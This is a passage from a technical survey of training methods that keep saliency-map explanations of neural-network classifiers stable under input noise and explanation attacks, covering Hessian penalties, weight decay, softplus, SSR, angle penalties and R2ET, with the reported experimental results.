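Here ℓ is the loss, z is a direction of length 1 and h is the step length. Dividing by h² would give an estimate of ‖Hz‖², but the penalty weight can include that factor. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute z by taking the sign of each entry of the gradient and rescaling the result to length 1, because the loss tends to curve strongly in the direction of its gradient. In their CIFAR-10 network, the cosine between the gradient and the Hessian's leading eigenvector averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

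A finite step also detects bends that the Hessian at x misses. For the softplus unit with β = 50 from the section on kinks, the Hessian at x has norm 0.0023, but a step of h = 0.4 towards the bend changes the gradient by 1.00, or 2.5 per unit of distance. *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024) uses a similar penalty to build small synthetic training sets, and it uses a finite step for the same reason, to control curvature in an area around x instead of at a point.

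The finite step works even for the logit of a ReLU network, where the exact Hessian penalty is zero, provided that the step crosses an edge between linear regions. However, a very small change in the weights does not switch any unit on or off at either of the two points, so the weight update can shrink the jump in the gradient, but the penalty provides no signal for moving the edge further away.

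Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, raising h to 1.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They then attacked it with a 20-step search that could shift every pixel value by up to 8. The network with ordinary training classified 94.9% of the unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The network trained with the penalty classified 81.2% and 36.3% correctly, and the one with adversarial training 79.4% and 43.7%. Low curvature therefore accounts for much of the robustness, though perhaps not all. The penalty takes two backward passes to compute, while a strong adversary in adversarial training needs around ten.

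The Hessian's Frobenius norm, estimated from 100 random vectors, also fell during training, although the penalty covered only one direction per image. The choice of direction is still a problem for saliency maps, because an attacker who wants to keep the score fixed moves roughly at right angles to the gradient, where a penalty along the gradient gives the least direct protection. Dombrowski and colleagues use random vectors, which cover all directions equally.

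### Weight decay, softplus and the penalty on CIFAR-10

Dombrowski and colleagues tested the Hessian penalty together with two indirect ways of lowering curvature. One is training with softplus activations and a small β. The other is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each update:

w → w − α(∂ℓ/∂w + λw)

where α is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Weight decay was already popular because it helps networks to perform well on new data. The argument that it should also stabilise saliency maps comes from the bounds that multiply weight norms. With one hidden layer the bound on the Hessian is (β/4)·‖W‖_F²·‖a‖, so halving all the weights divides it by 8.

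That argument is weaker than it looks. Halving the weights also divides the corresponding bound on the length of the map by 4, so the bound on the map's change only halves relative to the bound on its length. In a ReLU network, one can shrink all the weights and adjust the biases so that every score is multiplied by the same constant, which leaves the pattern of every map unchanged. If weight decay stabilises the pattern in a ReLU network, it must therefore do so by leading training to a function that differs by more than a constant factor.

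Dombrowski and colleagues used the same convolutional architecture throughout, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained 120 networks with a Hessian penalty, one for each combination of five strengths of weight decay, four values of β and six penalty weights. They trained another 25 without the penalty. For each network, they added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and calculated the Pearson correlation between the saliency maps before and after. At the highest noise level, 0.025, the standard deviation of the noise is 2.5% of the range of pixel values. If that range is 0 to 1, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 1.4.

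The combination they highlight has λ = 0.0005, β = 10 and ζ = 10⁻⁶. Compared with a ReLU network without weight decay, it raised the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.73 for the gradient, from 0.44 to 0.76 for Gradient×Input and from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients. Two methods that change the rules of the backward pass started with higher correlations. Guided Backpropagation, which blocks negative signals, rose from 0.78 to 0.94. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the score back from layer to layer, rose from 0.91 to 0.98.

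The full results make it possible to separate the three ingredients, here for the gradient map:

| Activation | Weight decay λ | Penalty weight ζ | Test accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | 0 | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 0 | 85.61% | 0.34 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 0 | 88.84% | 0.49 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 85.74% | 0.73 |
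| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁶ | 88.24% | 0.73 |

The Hessian penalty accounts for most of the gain. Adding this amount of weight decay to the penalty does not increase the correlation, but it raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Softplus with β = 10 has little effect by itself, but the exact penalty needs a smooth activation to work.

Stronger weight decay or a smoother activation comes fairly close to the Hessian penalty's results. With weight decay of λ = 0.005 alone, the ReLU network reached a correlation of 0.62 at 86.10% accuracy, slightly above the original network's accuracy. Doubling λ to 0.01 raised the correlation only to 0.64 and cut accuracy to 81.41%. Softplus with β = 1 and no weight decay reached 0.61 at 85.60%. Weight decay alone could therefore provide a good part of the benefit without the extra backward passes, at least against this kind of noise.

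The price of the penalty depends on its weight. With β = 5 and λ = 0.0005:

| Penalty weight ζ | Test accuracy | Correlation | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.76% | 0.53 | 59.6 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 88.68% | 0.63 | 32.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 88.31% | 0.73 | 16.7 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 87.75% | 0.83 | 7.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 86.35% | 0.88 | 3.0 |
| 10⁻³ | 84.74% | 0.91 | 1.2 |
| 10⁻² | 82.12% | 0.91 | 0.4 |

Up to ζ = 10⁻⁵, the penalty lowers accuracy by only one percentage point and raises the correlation by 0.30. Beyond 10⁻⁴, it lowers accuracy a lot for little gain in correlation. Between the last two rows, the Hessian norm falls by nearly two thirds and the correlation does not change, so a smaller Hessian does not always mean a steadier pattern. A comparison between networks also suggests this. With strong weight decay (λ = 0.005), β = 10 and no penalty, the average Hessian norm was 9.5 and the correlation 0.64,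 while the highlighted network had a larger norm, 17.7, and a higher correlation, 0.73. Weight decay probably shrinks the map along with its changes, and correlation does not depend on the map's scale.

The paper lists only one result for each setting, so small differences between results do not mean much. One network with λ = 0.01 reached only 64% accuracy, while networks with neighbouring penalty weights reached about 80%.

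### Why random noise is an easy test

Random noise usually changes a map much less than an attack of the same size can. For example, if the curvature of an image network is spread evenly over 100 of the 3,072 directions, which is roughly in line with the 6% error of the random-vector estimate, a typical random step changes the map only 18% as much as the worst step of the same length. Random noise is also an especially easy test for this penalty, because the typical change under small Gaussian noise is proportional to the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which the penalty reduces directly. Testing with noise is still useful for checking whether the penalty's effect carries over to test images.

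The test is also lenient because Dombrowski and colleagues summed the absolute values of the three colour channels at each pixel before calculating the correlation. A map in which every sign had flipped would therefore count as unchanged.

They also tried salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few random pixels fully black or white (only three at the lowest noise level). All three techniques still helped, but the gains from softplus and the Hessian penalty were smaller than with Gaussian noise. This would make sense if these techniques mainly reduce the score's curvature close to the image, because turning a pixel black or white changes its value a lot.

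Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, tested the same techniques against explanation attacks. Their score is the probability of the predicted class. The attack is designed to push the most important features out of the top k while keeping the prediction, and they measure stability by the share of the top k features that stay there. Their version of the Hessian penalty uses a finite step along the sign of the gradient, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do.

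On CIFAR-10, 66.5% of the top 50 features survived the attack in an ordinary ReLU network. The share was 64.2% with weight decay, 67.2% with softplus and 77.1% with the Hessian penalty. On MNIST, where the network compares two images, the penalty raised the share from 59.0% to 85.2%, and weight decay again made no difference. The penalty also raised it on two graph datasets, from 45.5% to 58.2% and from 69.4% to 75.0%. So the penalty still helps on images under a real attack, but weight decay may not. The strength of the decay could explain part of this, since Dombrowski's group also needed strong weight decay to get a large effect.

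On three tabular datasets, the penalty made the top eight features slightly less stable. The shares fell from 87.6% to 87.1% for income, from 83.0% to 78.4% for bank marketing and from 84.2% to 82.6% for criminal reoffending. Penalising the exact Hessian norm, which is feasible with so few features, helped on only one of the three datasets, so the finite-step estimate is not the main cause. Softplus alone did far better, with shares of 95% or more on all three. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty itself, which limits how far importance values move but does not keep the values of different features apart.

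### Smooth Surface Regularisation

Wang and colleagues designed Smooth Surface Regularisation (SSR) for ReLU networks. It penalises the largest eigenvalue of the closed-form loss Hessian from the section on kinks, H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ:

total loss = classification loss + c · (largest eigenvalue of H)

This H has no negative eigenvalues, so its largest eigenvalue is also its spectral norm. To compute it, they write the middle matrix as MMᵀ and set B = WM, so H = BBᵀ. They can then compute the same eigenvalue from BᵀB, which for CIFAR-10 is 10 × 10, while H is 3,072 × 3,072. Computing the logit gradients in W takes one backward pass per class, which is manageable with ten classes but would be a burden with ImageNet's thousand.

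In the main experiment, c was 300,000, the product of a penalty level of 0.3 and a scaling factor of one million. It was this large mostly because pixels were measured from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, which divides every second derivative by 255², or 65,025. For pixels between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues suggest a scaling factor of 1.

They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and attacked the saliency maps of 500 images, computing each map as the gradient multiplied by the input. The attacks could shift each pixel value by up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. One attack pushed important pixels out of the top 20, and the other steered the map towards a chosen target. The comparison included adversarial training and IG-NORM, a 2019 method that searches around each training input for the largest change in Integrated Gradients and penalises it.

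The table gives the average cosine distance between the original and attacked maps, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The averages are the paper's reported areas under a curve over the four budgets, divided by three.

| Training | Top-20 attack | Target attack | Training accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.23 | 0.24 | not listed | not listed |
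| SSR | 0.15 | 0.14 | 81.2% | 11 |
| Adversarial | 0.18 | 0.16 | 82.9% | 14 |
| IG-NORM | 0.04 | 0.01 | 49.5% | 26 |

SSR reduced the change in the map by more than a third. It was somewhat faster than adversarial training and took less than half as long as IG-NORM. IG-NORM gave by far the steadiest maps, but its network misclassified half of its own training images. A network that responds weakly to its input can easily have steady maps, so the steadiness of IG-NORM's maps is hard to compare with that of the others. Wang and colleagues also found IG-NORM sensitive to the starting weights and reported the best of several attempts.

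The comparison with adversarial training is weaker than the table suggests, because the training adversary could change an image by a Euclidean distance of only 0.25 on the scale of 0 to 255. Changing a single pixel value by one grey level is already a distance of 1. The paper reports that adversarial training gives much steadier maps when pixels run from 0 to 1, where the same number allows changes 255 times as large. It also reports that, for a larger ImageNet network whose training adversary could shift every pixel value by 8, the average cosine distance under the top-k attack was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for ordinary training. Even with the weak adversary, adversarial training slightly outperformed SSR for Integrated Gradients under the target attack.

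One NeurIPS reviewer asked for results from each method at many settings, so that readers could compare stability at equal accuracy. Another called SSR "way weaker than IG-Norm" and not much faster, and a third objected that the paper didn't measure how much the results vary. The final paper includes 11 SSR networks trained with the same settings, and all of them appear to have kept their advantage over ordinary training. It still lacks a fair comparison at equal accuracy.

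### What to penalise, and how strongly

The bound Kε depends on the spectral norm, so that is the natural norm to penalise for protection against attacks. Reducing the Frobenius norm far enough also works, because it is an upper limit on the spectral norm, but the two norms can rank networks differently. Suppose one Hessian has a single eigenvalue of 4 and zeros otherwise, while another has 3,072 eigenvalues of 0.1. The squared Frobenius norms are 16 and 30.7, so the Frobenius penalty is lower for the first, although its worst change in the map is 40 times as large.

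The spectral norm takes more work to compute for a general network. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, search for the direction v that maximises ‖Hv‖ with ten steps of gradient ascent, then treat v as fixed while they update the weights. Their scores are the differences between the logit of the true class and each of the others, so ten classes require nine searches per image, or 90 inner steps for every training step. A Frobenius penalty with one random vector needs a single Hessian-vector product. Their experiments cover MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, and measure only the robustness of predictions. Penalising the gradient and Hessian together did better than penalising the gradient alone, though on MNIST only for large input changes.

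In tests by Huang and colleagues, a penalty on the input Hessian improved the stability of explanations more than a penalty on the input gradient. This agrees with the theory, since a small gradient at x does not limit how fast the gradient changes.

Penalising the loss instead of the logit works for ReLU networks, even without a finite step. However, training can lower the Hessian of the loss by making predictions more confident, which does not make the logit map more stable. A penalty on the logit, with softplus activations or a finite step, is therefore better for users who look at logit maps. Those who look at log-probability maps can penalise the loss, because for a correct prediction the loss and the log-probability differ only in sign.

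The penalty weight has no standard value because it depends on the architecture, the score and the units of the input. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides the squared Frobenius norm by 255⁴, about 4.2 billion, so a ζ of 10⁻⁶ from one project may have no effect in another. A larger penalty is not always better. When Wang and colleagues raised the penalty level of SSR from 0.3 to 0.9, training accuracy after 25 epochs fell from 81% to 62%, and on some measures the maps were no steadier. The practical approach is to train with several weights and plot accuracy against stability under attack, as the reviewer had asked.

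### From training inputs to the ball around a new input

All of these penalties apply at the training inputs or a short step away from them, but a user needs to know how far the map can move anywhere in the ball around an input the network has never seen. Mustafa and colleagues bridge part of this gap with a stated assumption that the Hessian norm at x is about as large as its maximum over the ball. This holds if the score is nearly quadratic in the ball, but their training does nothing to ensure that.

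In principle, a network can have a Hessian penalty of zero and still have very unstable saliency maps. The second derivative of the earlier sine score, 0.01·sin(100x), is zero at x = 0, 0.0314, 0.0628 and so on. If the training inputs lie at these successive points, the exact penalty is zero, yet the slope alternates between 1 and −1 from one input to the next. Comparing slopes a finite step apart would reveal the problem, unless the step length were a multiple of 0.0628.

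Such a coincidence is unlikely, and the experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the benefit extends to test images and to some distance around them. How far it extends has to be measured for each network. One can search the ball for the maximum sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues, but a guarantee requires an upper limit on K or on the third derivatives. Singla and Feizi avoided the gap by penalising the guaranteed bound itself, which is valid at every input, including new ones. Their method needs smooth activations and a bound that stays reasonably tight as the network gets deeper, whereas the random-vector penalty works with any smooth network that one has the compute to train.

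## Why a small Hessian does not keep the direction or ranking

A Hessian penalty limits how far a saliency map can move in Euclidean distance, but viewers do not see that distance. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, for example to grey levels from 0 to 255, and viewers look for the brightest regions or the few most important features. They therefore read the map's direction (the relative sizes of its entries) or its ranking of the features.

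The quadratic score with the map (2, 1) at x = 0 shows the difference. The table compares two input changes of length 0.1.

| Input change δ | New map | Distance the map moves | Angle it turns | First entry minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.071, 0.071) | (2.28, 1.28) | 0.4 | 2.8° | 1.00 |
| (−0.071, 0.071) | (1.86, 1.14) | 0.2 | 5.0° | 0.72 |

The change that moves the map furthest turns it by 2.8 degrees and leaves the difference between the two features at exactly 1. The other change moves the map half as far but turns it by 5.0 degrees and cuts the difference by 28%. Reversing the signs of δ gives angles of 3.9 and 4.7 degrees.

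Only movement perpendicular to the map turns it, as in the curvature bound for attackers who keep the output fixed. *SORA* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, derives the same relation for the gradient of the training loss. In the first row of the table, the map moves by 0.4, but only 0.13 of that is perpendicular to the map, and most of the rest makes it longer. In the second row, the map moves by 0.2, of which 0.19 is perpendicular. The largest turn possible within the budget is 6.3 degrees, and the step that produces it moves the map by 0.31.

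*Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples with more features. In a small table of personal data, one altered map at a distance of 2.4 from the original has the same top three features, while another at a distance of only 1.1 has a different top three. For an image, a map at a distance of 0.10 shares 92% of its top 50 pixels with the original, while one at 0.07 shares only 36%.

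### Shrinking the last layer

Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* that a Hessian penalty can fall without the displayed maps becoming any steadier. If the last layer is fully connected, multiplying its weights and biases by a positive number α multiplies every logit, and its gradient and Hessian, by α. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predictions don't change, and neither does the direction of any map. But the squared Hessian norm is multiplied by α². With α = 0.1, the penalty in the quadratic example falls from 20 to 0.2 and the bound Kε from 0.4 to 0.04, while the angles in the table stay the same.

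Shrinking the logits to reduce the Hessian penalty also makes correct predictions less confident, which raises the classification loss. Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit leads by 5. Halving all logits divides the squared Hessian norm by four but raises the classification loss from 0.007 to 0.079. Whether training shrinks the logits depends on the penalty weight.

Joo and colleagues illustrate the problem with small networks trained on two-dimensional data. In one network, trained with an extra term that favours uncertain predictions, the gradients at two neighbouring inputs were close in Euclidean distance but pointed in very different directions. This shows that the problem can occur, but the network had no Hessian penalty, so we can't infer from it how often such penalties cause the problem. The same problem might also explain why Dombrowski and colleagues' strongest penalty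 shrank the Hessian further without making the maps any steadier.

Rescaling the maps before comparing them removes the effect from an evaluation. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), for example, scales every map to length 1 before measuring maximum sensitivity. Rescaling for evaluation does not close the loophole during training.

### Bounding the angle

Joo and colleagues measure a change of direction by ½(1 − cos θ), which is 0 if the two maps point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Their bound is a ratio of the Hessian norm to the gradient norm:

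½(1 − cos θ) ≤ (ε‖H(x)‖_F + terms of order ε²) / ‖∇f(x + δ)‖

To derive it, write g and g′ for the maps at x and x + δ, and n and n′ for the same maps rescaled to length 1. For unit vectors, ½(1 − cos θ) equals ¼‖n − n′‖². Two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, so this is at most ½‖n − n′‖. The triangle inequality gives

‖n − n′‖ ≤ 2‖g − g′‖/‖g′‖

and therefore

½(1 − cos θ) ≤ ‖g − g′‖/‖g′‖.

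The last step replaces ‖g − g′‖ with a first-order term, which is at most ε‖H(x)‖_F, and a remainder. The theorem gives no value for the remainder, so it does not guarantee a bound for a particular budget. Using Kε as the numerator would give a guaranteed bound.

Multiplying the score by α leaves the ratio unchanged, so rescaling cannot lower it. But the bound is very loose for small angles. For the 5.0-degree turn in the example, ½(1 − cos θ) is 0.0019 and the bound is 0.205. Halving the budget roughly quarters the true value but only halves the bound.

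*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* contains a tighter conversion from distance to angle. If the map moves by at most T, and T is smaller than the map's length, the new map lies in a ball of radius T around the old one. The line from the origin that just touches this ball makes the largest possible angle with the old map, so

θ ≤ arcsin(T/‖∇f(x)‖).

With T = Kε, this bound is guaranteed. In the example it gives arcsin(0.4/2.24), or 10.3 degrees, compared with a true maximum of 6.3 degrees.

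### Penalising the angle

Joo and colleagues add both kinds of change to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ_cos · ½(1 − cos θ) + λ₂ · ‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖

Here λ_cos and λ₂ are penalty weights, f is the logit of the true class, and δ is random noise that shifts each feature by up to a fixed amount. Each training step draws one δ per image. It also treats the map at x as a constant when updating the model's weights, which makes training about 25% faster with no significant loss of accuracy or stability.

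They keep the Euclidean term because a penalty on the angle alone lets the length of the gradient vary freely. The gradient could keep its direction throughout the ball but shrink almost to zero at the edge, and then reverse just outside. In their experiments, a large λ_cos also produced broken maps that highlighted edges whatever the image showed. Those maps were very stable under noise but did badly on a test of whether the highlighted pixels matter to the network.

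That test, called insertion, starts with a black image and restores the original pixels in the order of their importance in the map. The score is the average probability of the true class as the pixels are restored, so higher is better. Joo and colleagues also ran the test using the pixel order from a map produced after an explanation attack, which could change each pixel value in the image by up to 2 out of 255. The table shows their results for gradient maps of 18-layer networks with softplus activations (β = 3). ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

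| Dataset | Penalty | Accuracy | Cosine similarity under noise | Insertion | Insertion after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.0% | 0.724 | 40.8% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hessian | 93.3% | 0.864 | 46.6% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 93.3% | 0.908 | 49.3% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean and cosine | 93.0% | 0.931 | 53.4% | 48.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | None | 79.0% | 0.790 | 39.8% | 29.8% |
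| ImageNet-100 | Hessian | 78.9% | 0.830 | 42.4% | 33.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | Euclidean | 78.0% | 0.913 | 44.2% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | Euclidean and cosine | 78.0% | 0.942 | 45.2% | 37.0% |

The CIFAR-10 cosines of 0.724 and 0.931 correspond to angles of 44 and 21 degrees, so the combined penalty roughly halves the angle. Training with the combined penalty took 4.1 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 times as long on ImageNet-100, compared with 9.0 and 13.9 times for the Hessian penalty.

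The scaling loophole is probably not the main reason the Hessian penalty did worse. The Euclidean penalty has the same loophole, since multiplying the score by α also multiplies this penalty by α. Yet it accounts for about two thirds of the combined penalty's advantage over the Hessian penalty in cosine similarity on CIFAR-10, and about three quarters on ImageNet-100. Much of the gain may come from comparing gradients a finite step apart, which captures bends that the Hessian at x does not.

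The noise test also favours the combined penalty, because training minimised almost the same quantity. The attack is a harder test. On CIFAR-10, it lowered insertion by 9.1 percentage points without a penalty and by 4.5 with the combined penalty. On ImageNet-100, the drops were 10.0 and 8.2 points, so the combined penalty gave little extra protection against the attack.

### Gaps between features and the safe radius

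A small angle does not protect the ranking either. If the map (1, 0.98) changes to (0.98, 1), it turns by only 1.2 degrees, but a different feature is now the most important. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, therefore work with the gap between two features' importance:

h(x, i, j) = ∂f/∂xᵢ − ∂f/∂xⱼ

Their paper is the published version of the 2022 paper that tested the Hessian penalty under explanation attacks. The score is again the probability of the predicted class. Feature i ranks above feature j as long as the gap is positive.

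The gap changes with the input at the rate Hᵢ − Hⱼ, where Hᵢ is row i of the Hessian. Integrating along the straight line from x to x + δ, as in the derivation of Kε, gives

h(x + δ, i, j) ≥ h(x, i, j) − ‖δ‖ · max‖Hᵢ(y) − Hⱼ(y)‖ over all y in the ball.

Feature i therefore stays ahead of feature j for every δ within the ball that is shorter than the safe radius:

h(x, i, j) / max‖Hᵢ(y) − Hⱼ(y)‖

In the quadratic example the gap is 1. The rows of H are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and their difference (2, −2) has length 2.83, so the safe radius is 1/2.83 = 0.354. No larger radius is safe, because δ = (−0.25, 0.25) has exactly this length and changes the map to (1.5, 1.5), where the two entries tie. A step of any length along (1, 1), the direction that changes the map fastest, leaves the gap unchanged.

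The safe radius depends on the gap as well as the Hessian. If the linear part of the example were 2x₁ + 1.99x₂, the Hessian would be the same, but the gap would be 0.01 and the safe radius would fall to 0.0035. Scaling the score does not change the radius, because it multiplies the gap and the Hessian by the same factor.

A guaranteed safe radius requires the largest value of ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖ in the ball, which is about as hard to find as K. An upper bound on K is enough, because ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖ is at most √2 · K. In the example, K = 4, which gives a valid but smaller radius of 0.177.

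The set of top k features stays unchanged only if every feature in it stays ahead of every feature outside it, so the safe radius for the set is the smallest safe radius of any such pair. With k = 50 and the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, there are 48,700 pairs, and some pixel just inside the top 50 is likely to be nearly tied with one just outside. The guaranteed radius for the full set is then too small to be of much use, even if most of the top pixels are secure.

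### Ranking thickness

One could train a network to have a large safe radius, but Chen and colleagues found that training on the ratio was unstable and hardly converged. They use an average instead. The ranking thickness of a pair is the average gap on the line from x to a perturbed input x′, averaged again over a chosen distribution of x′:

Θ(i, j) = average over x′ of ∫₀¹ h(x + t(x′ − x), i, j) dt

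The top-k thickness is the mean of Θ over all pairs with one feature in the top k and one outside. Computing it directly would take many backward passes for each training input, so Chen and colleagues derive bounds:

h(x, i, j) − ½ε‖Hᵢ(x) − Hⱼ(x)‖ ≤ Θ(i, j) ≤ h(x, i, j) + ε(Lᵢ + Lⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the largest length of row i of the Hessian in the ball. In the quadratic example with ε = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.86 and the upper bound is 1.63. The factor ½ appears because the gap is averaged over the whole line, and on average a point on the line is only half as far from x as the endpoint.

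The lower bound holds only to first order. It uses the Hessian at x, and the proof in the paper's appendix replaces the gap along the line with its Taylor approximation, marked by an "≈" sign. For a quadratic score the approximation is exact, but in general the bound can fail. Take

f(x) = 0.01·sin(100x₁) + 0.5x₂

At x = 0 the map is (1, 0.5) and the Hessian is zero, so the lower bound on the thickness is 0.5. But on the line from 0 to x′ = (0.0314, 0), the first entry of the map goes from 1 to −1 and averages zero. If the distribution contains only this x′, the thickness is −0.5. Replacing ‖Hᵢ(x) − Hⱼ(x)‖ with its maximum over the ball guarantees that the lower bound holds. The upper bound and the safe radius already use such maxima.

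Even an exact positive thickness does not guarantee that the ranking is preserved, because the average gap along a line can be positive when the gap at the end is negative. In the quadratic example, a step of length 0.5 in the worst direction takes the gap from 1 to −0.41, but the average gap along the step is 0.29.

### Training for wider gaps

The training method, R2ET, widens the gaps and shrinks the Hessian at the same time:

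total loss = classification loss − λ₁ · Σᵢ Σⱼ h(x, i, j) + λ₂ · ‖H(x)‖

The sums run over the features i in the top k and the features j outside it. R2ET takes the ranking from the previous training iteration, so it needs no outside information about which features should matter. With d features, each top feature appears in d − k pairs and each other feature in k pairs, so the double sum reduces to a weighted sum of the map's entries, which is quick to compute. R2ET estimates the Hessian norm with a finite difference of gradients. Chen and colleagues say the method adds two backward passes in total.

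R2ET reduces to a Hessian penalty when λ₁ = 0, and it only widens the gaps when λ₂ = 0. Another version, R2ET-mm, compares only k pairs of features near the top-k boundary. The objective subtracts the gaps from the Hessian norm instead of dividing one by the other, so it can reward changes that do not increase the safe radius. For example, if the score becomes twice as steep everywhere, the gaps and the Hessian both double, but the safe radius stays the same.

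Chen and colleagues tested R2ET with the ranking attack they had used on the Hessian penalty. The attack works by reducing the gaps. The table gives the percentage of the top k features that stayed in the top k after the attack, with k = 8 for the three tabular datasets (Adult, Bank and COMPAS) and 50 for the rest. ADHD and BP contain brain networks. ROCT contains images of the retina, but its features are 512 neurons in a late layer of the network instead of pixels.

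| Dataset | Ordinary | Softplus | Hessian penalty | Adversarial training | R2ET, gaps only | R2ET | R2ET-mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 87.8 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 80.4 | 75.1 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 82.1 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.0 | 82.8 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 61.6 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
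| ROCT | 71.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 58.8 |
| BP | 69.4 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 73.8 |

The other baselines were weight decay, the exact Hessian norm, and SSR (the eigenvalue penalty of Wang and colleagues). None had the best result on any dataset. The Hessian penalty's 75.0% on BP came from a network with noticeably worse predictions than the others.

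Some version of R2ET comes first on most of the datasets, but often by a small margin. On Adult, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ROCT, the best version beats the best baseline by less than one percentage point, and the winning version varies by dataset. The clear successes are ADHD, where full R2ET leads by 12 points, and Bank, where widening the gaps alone kept every top feature in place. On COMPAS, softplus without any penalty did best. Chen and colleagues recommend the gaps-only versions for data with few features and the full method for data with many, which matches most of the results in the table.

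Results from one R2ET network support the view that the Hessian is a poor guide to ranking stability. On COMPAS, the researchers counted how many attack steps it took to make a top feature and another feature swap places. Across inputs, this number had a correlation of 0.89 with thickness and only 0.06 with the Hessian norm. Some correlation with thickness is expected because thickness describes the gaps near x, but the near-zero correlation with the Hessian norm is striking.

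An attack that maximised the Euclidean change in the map often left the ranking fairly intact. For the ordinary network on ADHD, 81.1% of the top features survived this attack, compared with 45.5% under the ranking attack. Testing with only the Euclidean attack can therefore make a ranking look much more robust than it is.

On ROCT, by contrast, the Euclidean attack did more damage than the ranking attack to every version of R2ET. Between 60% and 71% of the top features survived, compared with 77.7% for the ordinary network. These results show that a network trained against small gaps can still be more vulnerable than an ordinary one to a different kind of attack. Chen and colleagues argue that R2ET's link to the safe radius protects it against all attacks. The safe radius covers every attack within it, but R2ET does not compute a radius for any input.

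R2ET's benefits also do not always extend to other attribution methods. When Chen and colleagues attacked Integrated Gradients rankings, R2ET raised the surviving share from 82.8% to 90.4% on MNIST but lowered it from 71.8% to 54.0% on Adult.

### What counts as a change

How fragile a map appears depends on the measure of similarity. The table applies five measures to a row of five pixels with the map (1, 10, 6, 5, 0). The column on order is the share of all pairs of pixels that keep their order, which is how *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's rank correlation. (The usual version rescales this share to run from −1 to 1.)

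| New map | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Pairs in the same order | Top 2 kept | Top 2 kept to within one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value halved: (0.5, 5, 3, 2.5, 0) | 6.4 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two values swapped: (1, 10, 5, 6, 0) | 1.4 | 0.99 | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Everything one pixel to the right: (0, 1, 10, 6, 5) | 11.1 | 0.62 | 60% | 50% | 100% |

Halving every value moves the map a long way in Euclidean distance, but a viewer who sees a rescaled map sees no difference. The swap changes the map very little in distance or angle, but it replaces one of the top two entries. Shifting the whole map by one pixel gives a poor score on every measure except the last, although a person looking at a large image would probably not notice.

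*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) argues that studies have exaggerated fragility by treating small shifts in the positions of top pixels as real changes. Its measure, LENS, counts a top pixel as kept if the other map has a top pixel no more than w pixels away in each direction. For Integrated Gradients on MNIST, the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues left an overlap of only about 40% in the top 100 pixels, but a tolerance of one pixel raised it to more than 90%. For gradient maps on ImageNet, 38% of the top pixels stayed in place under random noise, and 79% counted as kept with a tolerance of three pixels.

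These results support a milder reading of the finding by Ghorbani and colleagues that random noise replaces most of the top 1,000 pixels. Many of the new pixels are close to the ones they replace, and such short moves matter little to a doctor who wants to know which region to examine. They do matter to someone who uses the exact pixels, for example to delete them and see how the prediction changes.

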